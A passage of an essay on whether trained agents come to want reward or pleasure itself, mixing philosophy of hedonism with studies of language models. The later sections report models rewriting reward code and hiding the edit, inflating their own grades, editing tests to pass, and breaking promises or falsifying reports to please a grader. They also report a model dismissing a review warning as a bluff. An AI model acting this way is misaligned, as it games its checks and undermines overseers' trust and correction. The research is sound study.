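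Byrnes similarly argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that continued updates tend to make an agent's desires increasingly match its reward, including any mistakes in how its designers defined that reward. An agent that avoided certain experiences to prevent such updates would keep whatever desires it had when it began doing so. These desires might depend on details of its training environment, or even on the random numbers used to set up its network.

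### Rivals for the credit

Training could also attach value to visible signs of reward instead of the anticipated feeling. Byrnes imagines a machine that gives you a delicious cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. The cookie is easy to notice and comes just before the reward, so you would come to want the cookies and not the clouds, and you would take the cookies directly if you could. If someone instead secretly put a device in your brain's reward system and switched it on whenever you looked at a wispy cloud, Byrnes thinks you would come to like looking at wispy clouds. The cloud would then be the last noticeable thing before the reward.

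The second case is a problem for the felt-reward argument if the device also makes you feel good. The feeling would accompany every reward, yet Byrnes expects much of the credit to go to looking at the clouds. You could later learn to anticipate the feeling, but by then the clouds would already predict the reward.

For the same reason, Byrnes's plan for the reward button includes a video feed, so that the AI can see someone press it. The press would then be a clear event just before each reward, and the AI would come to want the press. In a reply to a comment, Byrnes says that this isn't the same as wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when you are hungry isn't. He thinks the AI in his plan would probably not want reward itself, though he can't rule it out. Training might therefore assign credit to a visible button that it would otherwise assign to the glow. Byrnes also calls the plan terrible,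 because a sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the button.

Byrnes sees no contradiction between this plan and Turner's essay, because Turner denies that every agent will come to want the button pressed, and Byrnes is describing how to train one that does. He also describes a way to hide the button. After the AI sends an email, its operators pause it while they read the email and decide on a score. The AI receives the reward as soon as they restart it, so the reward seems to come directly from sending the email. Without a visible sign of reward that could also get credit, more of the credit could go to the email and any anticipated feeling.

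The calculation is the same whether or not the shared feature is a feeling. A light on the bin that came on before every reward would also gain value, and so would the robot's expectation that its sensor was about to fire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a similar possibility, that an AI system comes to care about the mechanisms that give it feedback. Exploiting flaws in its reward could reinforce a habit of thinking about how to influence those mechanisms, whether or not the system felt anything.

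Pleasure could still have an advantage if it made the shared feature more noticeable, or available earlier or across more tasks. Human pleasures often have all three properties. A strong pleasure is hard to ignore, and a baby can enjoy milk long before it understands where milk comes from. But an engineer could give an unfeeling signal the same properties by making it strong and supplying it from the start of training.

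### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its parts. Byrnes defends a similar model of the brain in *Valence & Normativity*. In his model, the value of imagining a teddy bear on your bed is a weighted average of the values you give to that teddy bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed. The weights depend on what you are paying attention to, and salience plays the same role in the calculation.

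One apparent exception is that you can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat even though you dislike the enemy. Byrnes says this is possible because the sum applies only to the brain's learned estimate, which innate social drives can override. You can also enjoy the thought of avoiding traffic, but perhaps only because you are imagining a clear road. He admits he hasn't worked out all the details.

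A neural network with several layers can also learn to value combinations. A robot with such a network might give a high value to the glow together with trash in the bin, and no value to either alone. During ordinary training, it would predict its rewards just as well as a robot that valued the glow by itself, but it would place no value on pressing the button. The linear robot can't learn this pattern because it must give the glow the same weight in every situation.

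The calculation also starts from zero, but a language model may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, which would give those thoughts a head start over any new feature. Byrnes's account may not apply to language models. He thinks most of their behaviour comes from imitating text, and that they have no clear equivalent of the brain's separation between expecting and wanting.

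Finally, the calculation assumes that the robot anticipates the good feeling before it chooses. If it noticed the feeling only after the update, the feeling would have zero salience at the time of the choice and would get no credit. Byrnes's rule allows a feeling to gain value while it is happening, but REINFORCE can strengthen only features that are active when the agent acts. A language model trained this way would need to expect a good feeling while it was still writing its answer. The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found might predict success at that point, but the prediction would not necessarily feel pleasant.

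## Pleasure as the cause of a desire and as its object

Even if the trash robot learns to give its glow a high value, it may want the glow only as a sign that the work is going well. The fourth premise of the felt-reward argument adds that the robot comes to want the pleasure for its own sake. Philosophers have long argued about whether people want pleasure in this way, and their dispute closely resembles the one about reward in AI systems.

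### Two kinds of hedonism

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1780 that nature has placed us "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Garson points out in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) that this is ambiguous. One reading is that pleasure is the only thing we ultimately want. Garson calls this view inferential hedonism, since it holds that a person wants a warm meal or a friend's recovery only because they have inferred that it will bring them pleasure.

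Bentham's remark could also mean that pleasure determines which of our desires last. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can want almost anything for its own sake, but each such desire lasts only because pleasure accompanies it. A parent might want their child to be happy without thinking about their own pleasure, but the desire would fade if the child's happiness stopped giving the parent pleasure.

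The pleasure can come from imagination alone. Garson gives the example of a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it, but enjoys imagining it. Similarly, someone can keep wanting revenge because they enjoy thinking about it, even if they know they wouldn't enjoy the revenge itself.

Both views concern ultimate desires, which are desires for things we want for their own sake. An instrumental desire is one we have only because we believe satisfying it will help satisfy another, such as wanting a bus ticket in order to get home. Garson adds that an instrumental desire can become ultimate. The robot might first want its glow as a sign of progress and later want it for its own sake.

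If we replace pleasure with reward, inferential hedonism becomes the view that a trained agent pursues its reward. Reinforcement hedonism becomes Turner's view that reward shapes an agent's wants without being the object of those wants. His pizza-eater wants pizza because eating it led to reward in the past, not because they have inferred that it will do so again. However, Garson is writing about pleasure that people feel, while Turner's argument also covers agents that never detect their reward.

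Garson admitted that he had no argument that only pleasure can maintain an ultimate desire. Addiction looks like an exception, since on Berridge's account an addict's wanting can stay strong long after the drug has stopped giving much pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism would also be undermined if a common cause, such as dopamine, both produced pleasure and strengthened desires, while pleasure did not strengthen them. Garson did not consider the evidence on this decisive.

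The fourth premise is weaker than inferential hedonism, because it requires only that at least one of an agent's ultimate desires be for pleasure. A robot that wanted both clean floors and its glow for their own sake would be a counterexample to inferential hedonism but not to the fourth premise. Showing that people care about things other than pleasure therefore doesn't refute the premise.

If pleasure reinforces desires, as reinforcement hedonism holds, then a desire for pleasure would be unusually likely to persist once an agent had it. Satisfying that desire always involves some pleasure, whereas someone who gets the pizza they wanted may not enjoy it. But this doesn't explain how the agent would acquire a desire for pleasure.

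### Butler's stone

The clergyman Joseph Butler gave an early argument against inferential hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, published in the 1720s. He observes that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy eating it no more than swallowing a stone. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, he concludes that the appetite is for the food itself, not the pleasure of eating it. If the robot's glow worked the same way, it would come from getting the clean floor the robot already wanted, and a robot that didn't care about trash would feel no glow at the bin.

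Butler's conclusion needs more support. Someone might have an appetite for food only because eating ends the discomfort of hunger, and still enjoy food more than stones. Some pleasures also seem not to need a prior appetite. The rats without dopamine still made liking reactions to sugar, and if those reactions indicate pleasure, an agent can enjoy something it doesn't want. An engineer might then be able to build a robot that felt pleasure at the bin before it cared about trash.

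Butler thinks people have a general desire for their own happiness, which he calls self-love, alongside their appetites for particular things. He attributes self-love to all feeling creatures that can reflect on their own happiness. An appetite such as hunger doesn't require this reflection. Butler thus agrees with the felt-reward argument that being able to think about its own pleasure can give a creature something new to want.

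But Butler also thinks that self-love can't make anyone happy by itself. On his account, happiness comes from getting things we have an appetite for, so a person who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to enjoy. Too much concern for one's own happiness can distract from the things that would bring it. Similarly, a robot that stopped caring about trash to concentrate on its glow might lose the glow as well.

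A robot with a button that directly produced pleasure would avoid this problem, because it could have the pleasure without wanting anything else. People have few ways to produce pleasure so directly. Even if Butler is right that people can't live for pleasure alone, a trained agent might be able to.

Butler also gives the example of people who ruin themselves for revenge or friendship. They don't seem to be calculating their own advantage, but an inferential hedonist can reply that they expected to feel worse if they held back. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson concluded that social psychology had been unable to establish that altruism exists, because someone can always explain a kind act by inventing an "internal reward" of this kind. In their book *Unto Others* (1998),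 they therefore looked for evidence in evolution.

### Whether caring directly is more reliable

Sober and Wilson ask how natural selection could have led human parents to look after their children. It might have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it might have given them ultimate desires only for their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and made them feel good when their children did well and bad when they did badly. It might also have combined the two. They see no reason to think that one design was harder to evolve or used more energy than another. As Garson puts it, there is no reason to think that representing someone else eating ice cream takes more effort than representing oneself eating it. The comparison therefore depends on which design is more reliable.

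Some of Sober and Wilson's arguments are about the strength of the parent's feelings. A hedonistic parent must get more pleasure from a thriving child than from chocolate ice cream or a head massage, which they think would take tricky engineering. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, answers that fear poses the same problem. The sight of a tiger has to frighten you much more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run away, and natural selection produced that difference.

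Stich takes another of their arguments more seriously. A hedonistic parent helps only because they believe something like "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad". In a more complicated version, they already feel bad and believe that helping will stop the feeling. This parent must also know that they feel bad and why, so the design relies on introspection, as the felt-reward argument does. But experience or a mistaken theory could undermine either belief. A parent who helped several times and felt no better might stop helping. A parent who wanted the child to do well would need no belief about their own feelings.

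Stich objects that some belief-like states are harder to change. He calls these sub-doxastic states. One example is the grammatical rules that many linguists think we follow without knowing it. A speaker can be completely mistaken about these rules and still speak the same way. If the link between helping a child and feeling better were equally hard to change, a hedonistic parent would help as reliably as an altruistic one. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists.

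Garson replies that the hedonistic design would still have more parts, and so more ways to fail. For example, a mutation might prevent the stubborn belief from developing. Even a small difference in reliability can matter over many generations. This reasonably answers the claim that the two designs are *equally* reliable, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Stich's example of fear also suggests that natural selection sometimes works through feelings even when a simpler design is conceivable.

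The argument applies only partly to the trash robot. If the robot wants clean floors only for the sake of its glow, it will lose interest in them when it finds an easier way to get the glow, so caring about the floors directly keeps them clean more reliably. But training favours whatever earns reward, whether or not the floors are clean. When a dirty floor can earn a high score, wanting the reward is the more reliable way to earn it, as Christiano argued against Turner. Wanting the glow would have the same advantage only if the glow tracked the score.

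Sober and Wilson think that a parent with both motives would be the most reliable, because each motive could back up the other. If each failed independently on one occasion in ten, both would fail together on only one in a hundred. Stich replies that backups have disadvantages and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. Humans, for example, have no second heart. Even if the argument for mixed motives succeeds, it doesn't undermine the fourth premise, because a parent with both motives would still have an ultimate desire for pleasure.

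### What pleasure is about

Whether the robot comes to want its glow or the clean floor may depend on what the glow is about. On one traditional view, pleasure is a good and attractive quality of some experiences, and it is about nothing beyond itself. When a pizza tastes good, the good thing is the experience, and the pizza matters only as its cause. An agent that learned from such pleasures would learn to want the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, hedonistic explanations of this kind were prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but most twentieth-century thinkers rejected them.

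Other philosophers compare pleasure to the command "more of this!", where "this" is the experience the person is having, and displeasure to the command "less of this!". In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers (2023) discusses a version by Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward in which each command also refers to itself, as in "more of me!" On this account, too, a pleasant meal would direct the eater towards having more of the experience. Carruthers argues that if all our decisions were based on such commands, we would make every decision in order to have certain experiences, which is a form of hedonism.

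A command of this kind could refer to an experience without the agent having any concept of experience, much as someone can point to an object without naming it. The second premise of the felt-reward argument is still necessary, though, because a command to continue the present glow would not be enough for planning. To arrange for a glow tomorrow, the robot would need to represent glows when it wasn't having one.

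Commands could also be about the world. Manolo Martínez has tentatively suggested that the unpleasantness of fear might mean "less of this!" about an approaching bear rather than about the experience of seeing it. A robot with such pleasures would learn to want more trash in the bin. Carruthers replies that the urge to escape the bear is separate from the unpleasantness of fear, because recognising the danger produces each of them directly. The experiments on wanting and liking give this reply some support by showing that motivation and pleasure can occur separately.

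Carruthers himself thinks that pleasure represents its object as good. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short article about one of his books, he uses the example of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure of tasting it represents the taste as good to some degree, roughly as sight represents an object as near or far. The person doesn't need to think "this is good", and many animals that can't have such thoughts may feel the same kind of pleasure. A person who learns from this pleasure learns to want strawberries.

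Carruthers takes the goodness that pleasure represents to be adaptive value, roughly how much something helps an animal survive and reproduce. He argues that pleasure has its role in learning and decisions because it carries information about this value. A robot has no evolutionary past, so its glow would presumably carry information about whatever made the glow useful in training, which could be how much reward an option tended to bring. Even then, the robot would want the can in the bin rather than reward, just as people want strawberries rather than more copies of their genes.

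Carruthers gives several arguments for thinking that pleasure represents value rather than being a command to have more of an experience. First, commands seem unnecessary. If an apple tastes better than you expected, your brain raises the value it has stored for eating apples, and this explains why you choose apples more often. Second, pleasure seems to depend on circuits linking the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, with the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. If pleasure were a command, we would expect to find it nearer the regions that plan actions and keep goals active. Finally, people stare at gruesome accidents. If the horror they feel were a command to have less of the experience, we would expect them to look away automatically.

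These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. A defender of commands could say that a separate mechanism holds our attention on anything alarming, even while the horror motivates us to look away. The argument from brain regions holds only if a command must be near the machinery that carries it out. The point about apples is stronger, because every learning rule described so far uses a quantity of value and needs no command.

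### Choosing by present feelings

Carruthers accepts much of what attracts people to hedonism, including the claim that pleasure and displeasure are the common scale on which people and animals compare their options, as when someone weighs the taste of honey against the pain of bee stings. But he distinguishes between a feeling you have now and one you expect to have later, and so avoids the apparent implication that a person who saves a life does it to feel good or to avoid feeling bad.

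When you decide what to do, you imagine the options one at a time. Your brain responds to each imagined outcome much as it would to the real one, with some pleasure or displeasure. This present feeling becomes part of how you represent the option and makes it attractive or repellent. You then usually choose the option that is most pleasant to imagine, unless it conflicts with a goal you already have. You don't need to believe that the option will bring you pleasure. A rescuer, for example, acts because saving a life seems good, and it seems good because they feel pleasure at the thought of it.

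In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Smithies defends a similar view in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, where wanting something is a disposition to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. Garson's monk would fit both accounts well, since his desire involves enjoying the thought of something he never expects to have.

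The distinction between present and expected feelings also helps explain Byrnes's indifference to cocaine. If we choose by how we feel now when we imagine an option, his belief that the drug would feel intense has little effect on his choice, because it doesn't change how he feels when he imagines taking it.

Still, an imagined outcome can include the person's own feelings. Someone booking a massage may imagine lying on the table feeling wonderful, and take pleasure in that thought. On Carruthers's account, the massage then attracts them partly because of the feeling it would bring. His argument shows that we can choose things without aiming at pleasure, but it gives no reason to think that we can never aim at it.

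Turner's choice between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza illustrates the difference. Someone who only imagined eating the pizza would probably find it attractive, even after being told it would taste of nothing. Someone who also imagined how dull the meal would be might choose the pleasure. If Turner is right that most people would choose the pleasure, expected feelings do influence choice, at least when a question draws attention to them.

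### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's proposal that reward is evidence about value resembles Carruthers's view, but it starts from the two roles reward has in the standard theory, which are to update the agent and to be what the agent tries to achieve. If the innate signals from things like food and sex filled both roles, science and love would be mere means of getting more of those signals. If reward were instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we would need to explain how we acquired them, since learning a new goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

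De Font-Reaulx therefore assigns the roles to separate things. Reward signals do the updating, but the mind aims at a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. The agent never observes this quantity directly. It considers various hypotheses about what has basic value, and each reward signal makes some of them more likely and others less. Its estimate of how good a situation s is then combines them:

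V(s) = Σθ b(θ) × Vθ(s)

Here θ is a hypothesis about what has basic value, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives to θ, and Vθ(s) is how good situation s would be if θ were true. The sum covers all the hypotheses. Such an agent can also revise its estimates by reasoning. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less.

De Font-Reaulx expects such an agent to dismiss a self-made reward as misleading. An example with invented numbers shows when it would. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that only clean floors have basic value, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that only the glow does. In ordinary training, clean floors, glows and rewards always occur together, so both hypotheses predict every reward equally well and the probabilities don't change.

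The robot then presses a button that gives it a glow and a reward while the trash stays on the floor. If only the glow has basic value, this reward is just what the robot should expect. If only clean floors have it, a reward here would be surprising, and the robot might give it a probability of 0.1 to allow for malfunctions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the glow is what matters becomes:

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53

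After a second press, the probability rises to 0.92. If the robot had known from the start that the button sends a reward whatever the state of the floor, both hypotheses would predict the reward with certainty, and the probability would stay at 0.1 however often the robot pressed. As de Font-Reaulx suggests, knowing where the reward comes from protects the robot's original goal.

This protection fails if the robot is certain from the start that only the feeling itself, the glow, matters. The button then doesn't mislead the robot, because the glow it produces is real and the reward correctly indicates that a glow has occurred.

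De Font-Reaulx's account allows for such a robot. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation, so it need not exist in the world. His example is Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness. We can fully explain how Kurt behaves even if nothing is holy, and we could explain a mind that aimed at pleasure in the same way. So although a rational agent would have no reason to give itself misleading evidence, whether a self-made reward is misleading depends on what the agent aims at.

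The psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, holds that a fixed reward function determines what a reinforcement learner seeks for its own sake. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. This sounds like the view that Turner attacks, but Sripada also distinguishes a reward object in the world from the reward signals it produces in the head. A child who enjoys watching athletes and spending time with their father and friends may become attached to the Detroit Lions football team, which then becomes a source of reward signals. The fan would presumably want the Lions to win, not just to receive the signals.

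### When a feeling becomes something to want

Carruthers holds that pleasure in a pizza represents the pizza as good, and that the mind can also evaluate its own states. Barlassina objects with the example of a general and a saint who both feel pride when a crowd applauds them. The general enjoys his pride, while the saint is mortified by his, because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint makes two evaluations. His achievements seem good to him, but his pride seems bad when he notices it. Carruthers explains depression similarly. Nothing seems good to the depressed person, and this itself seems bad to them.

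If pride can seem bad to the saint, the robot's glow could seem good to the robot. For that to happen, the robot would have to notice the glow, think about it separately from the trash, and respond to that thought with pleasure, or with whatever plays the role of pleasure in its decisions. Introspective access makes the thought possible but doesn't guarantee the response, since a robot could notice every glow and still be as indifferent to it as most people are to the sound of their own breathing.

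The response might be built in, or credit assignment might produce it by giving value to the anticipated feeling. In either case, an account on which pleasure is about the pizza allows for a desire for pleasure, but implies that this desire requires a further step. The other two accounts don't require that step, because they treat the feeling as attractive in itself or as a command to have more of it.

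People's use of painkillers suggests that they often want relief from pain for its own sake. Someone whose dentist has just repaired a tooth may know that the remaining ache is no sign of danger and still want it to stop. If pain mattered only as evidence of damage, this knowledge should stop the ache from bothering them. Carruthers could say that the ache itself now seems bad, and de Font-Reaulx could say that comfort is among the things that have basic value. Either way, they would be conceding that people want some changes in how they feel for their own sake. Pain may be a special case, since it is hard to ignore and interferes with other activities, but it would be surprising if nothing similar were true of pleasure.

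The same idea suggests a test for the robot. A driver who learns that the fuel gauge is stuck at "full" stops being glad to see that reading. Suppose the robot learns that its glow now comes on at random, regardless of trash or success. If it loses interest in the glow, it wanted the glow only as a sign. If it keeps seeking the glow, and not as a means to anything else, the fourth premise is true of it, at least for pleasure. Whether it also wants its reward signal depends on whether the glow still accompanies the +1.

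## Pursuing reward from knowledge of the training process

In the felt-reward argument, pleasure lets an agent learn to pursue reward. The rival claim is that knowing how its reward is produced could do the same. Language models are the obvious test case because they learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

### Thinking about reward before training starts

Turner's original argument against expecting agents to pursue reward depended partly on timing. He reasoned that an agent would come to care mainly about reward only if thoughts about reward were reinforced early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know what reward is. People fit this pattern, because they come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

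Turner no longer accepts this argument for language models. He had been picturing someone training a robot with a "+1" button, and hadn't appreciated how much a language model learns before reinforcement learning begins. Its thoughts about reward can therefore be reinforced from the first task.

He has two other reasons for thinking reward pursuit is more likely than he did in 2022. First, models learn from their training text a stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and a model that classifies itself as a smart AI may then behave that way. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to direct than he expected. An engineer could instruct a model to prioritise reward. To make the priority last, the engineer could collect the model's answers under that instruction, then train the model on them with the instruction removed.

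Only the argument about timing relies on reinforcement learning to create the goal. A model could imitate reward-seeking AIs, or obey an instruction to seek reward, without reinforcement.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously make a system pursue reward, and he has described what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a trained system that chose reward over the task in the choice test more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering the program that computes it or deceiving whoever assigns it.

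To show that the behaviour was spontaneous, researchers would need further evidence that the model wasn't just copying a stereotype, such as the same behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI.

The condition about influencing the signal excludes most reward hacking. Turner thinks that in nearly all observed cases, the model found an unintended way to score well without tampering with the scoring.

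He supports this with an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a Claude model on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The model could earn reward by flattering a user's political views in an early task, and by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work in a later one. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered other code to avoid detection. A model without this training never rewrote the reward code in 100,000 trials.

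This was reward tampering, but it happened in only about one trial in 700, far too rarely to count as reward pursuit. It looks more like a habit of exploiting loopholes that occasionally spread to a new loophole. The result also comes from a 2024 model, and AI companies have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since then.

### What a model might mean by "reward"

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X." Turner lists four things this could reflect:

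- The model is speaking loosely and uses "reward" to mean doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AIs reason about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

The sentence fits all four readings equally well. A model can also act on a thought about reward without writing it down. So to find out what a model is pursuing, researchers need to look at how its behaviour changes when the way to earn reward changes.

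### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods have a model evaluate its own work, which could give it control over its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that a reward-maximising agent would exploit this. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent can always give itself a 1, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, where γ is less than 1. Giving itself full marks forever is then worth:

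1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

One round of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is 1 − r less than 1/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at least 1 − r by working honestly for that round. The proof shows the best way to maximise reward, but not that training produces an agent with that aim.

Africa and Ting then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grades as reward. In another, it also graded its answers, but its reward depended on their actual quality. In a third, it gave no grades.

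When Llama's grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. When grades determined the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews.

Inflation for summaries was still about 0.55 when the grades didn't count, although it was near zero or negative for the other tasks. The scoring method may explain part of this, because it compares a summary's words with those in a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score.

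Giving oneself full marks for bad work is a simple form of wireheading. But the models needn't have wanted reward, or even known that their grades produced it. A model could not tell from its prompt whether its grades counted, because the prompts were the same either way.

REINFORCE can explain the result even if the model never thinks about reward. Suppose the baseline is 0.5. If the model happens to give itself 0.9, the update is multiplied by 0.4, which makes that grade more likely. If it gives itself 0.3, the multiplier is −0.2, which makes that grade less likely. Over many rounds, the model gets into the habit of giving itself high grades.

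A further test could show whether the trained model had learned more than a habit of giving high grades. Researchers could convince it that low grades would now earn the most reward. A model with only the habit would keep giving high grades, while one using its knowledge of the reward channel would switch to low ones.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about the grader by training them on invented news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to programs that build a list in a single compact expression, while users preferred a longer form called a for-loop. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set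 and compared the programs the two copies wrote.

Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about the grader's preference and half about the users'. The documents only described these preferences and never showed an AI following them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might follow it on the assumption that users shared it. A model made a similar inference in an earlier version of the experiment. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and gave it documents in which European law required the compact form. The model concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and used the compact form.

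The researchers measured how far a model sided with the grader as follows:

grader gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂

R₁ is the share of programs that use the compact form when the grader prefers it and the users don't. R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It gives more weight to a change from 89% to 99% than to one from 50% to 60%, because a share already near 100% has little room to rise. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'.

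They applied this measure to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. They tested three choices of programming style, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short programming tasks and less certain on some longer ones.

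The researchers then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. A supervisor would give the model the access it needed only if it promised never to use a certain editing tool, but the model needed that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

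| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the late version much more honest, but learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little, because the late version already broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. The late version also changed its behaviour far more than the early one in a second test, in which it could falsify a regulatory report.

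Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two other models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the tests. The raw difference between R₁ and R₂, averaged over the grader's three opponents, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

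A fixed habit can't explain these results, because the two copies of each model differed only in what they had learned about the grader and its opponent. The models used their beliefs about what the grader rewarded, but they didn't pass the choice test, because they never gave up the task for reward. The model broke the promise to get its task done, and a program can work equally well with either style.

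Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions of o3 were better at absorbing the documents, or more likely to remember them because they reasoned for longer. They concluded that none of the alternatives they examined adequately explained the increase. But when the models' written reasoning mentioned anyone's preferences, it was almost always the grader's, and the later versions generally mentioned these more often.

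This could mean that the late version was more likely to consider the grader, but gave the grader's approval no more weight when it did. Greater salience and greater weight are hard to tell apart, and reinforcement learning could produce both, since a more salient feature also gets more credit for the reward.

Researchers at Anthropic have found related evidence inside their models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The rival claim requires a state like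 this, one that represents reward, is active during training and affects what the model does.

### Offering reward in the prompt

A simpler method is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. If the task was to give the user an odd number, the model chose reward over the task.

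Højmark and colleagues selected this example, so we can't infer from it how often models do this. Across all their tests of this general type, the early and late versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. That is well below the 70% that Turner's prediction requires, and in most of these cases the models did not try to change the reward signal itself.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a similar conflict between a direct instruction and a hint about what earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the finished product, which had received safety training. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint after they told it that doing so would be misaligned. In another variant, they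 warned it that people would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint, and it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

A model may recognise such tests as tests and guess what the tester wants, so it can appear to resist reward while pursuing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 considered whether a stated grader preference was a trap. Adding a short line to the prompt to encourage such suspicion turned gaps of 19 and 40 percentage points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. In another example, a model chose the users' preference over the stated grader's because it expected the real graders to reward loyalty to users.

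This problem gets worse as models think more about how people evaluate them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as training continued. This increase may also explain why the late version of o3 did not appear more reward-seeking than the early one in tests that stated preferences in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, because the prompt then contains no stated conflict to arouse suspicion.

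### Wanting reward as a means

A model that responds to its beliefs about the grader may want reward for its own sake, which AI researchers call a terminal goal, or only instrumentally, as a means to another goal. For example, it might care about some outcome in the world and expect its developers to change that goal if it scored low. While someone is grading it, it would then behave just like a model that wanted the score itself.

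Neither Højmark and colleagues' measure nor the choice test distinguishes wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means. In the choice test, an agent that wanted the button's +1 only to avoid modification would still press the button. The difference matters to the felt-reward argument because a desire for reward as a means would not satisfy its fourth premise.

One of the researchers, commenting on the toy environment, thinks we can't tell whether o3 simply wanted reward on the task in front of it, as many people concluded from its behaviour. A model that wants reward as a means to something else may reason about reward just as often, and o3's reasoning contains so many guesses about what the testers want it to think that it supports almost any interpretation.

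Another commenter replied that a model with a hidden long-term goal would probably avoid such obvious bait, because taking it would reveal its misalignment. The researcher answered that o3 had so far been trained only for capability, so nothing had yet taught it that looking misaligned had bad consequences. A model with a longer-term goal might also learn that pursuing reward directly usually works, and stop thinking about that goal each time. The researcher doubted that o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but did not think its behaviour in these tests could rule one out.

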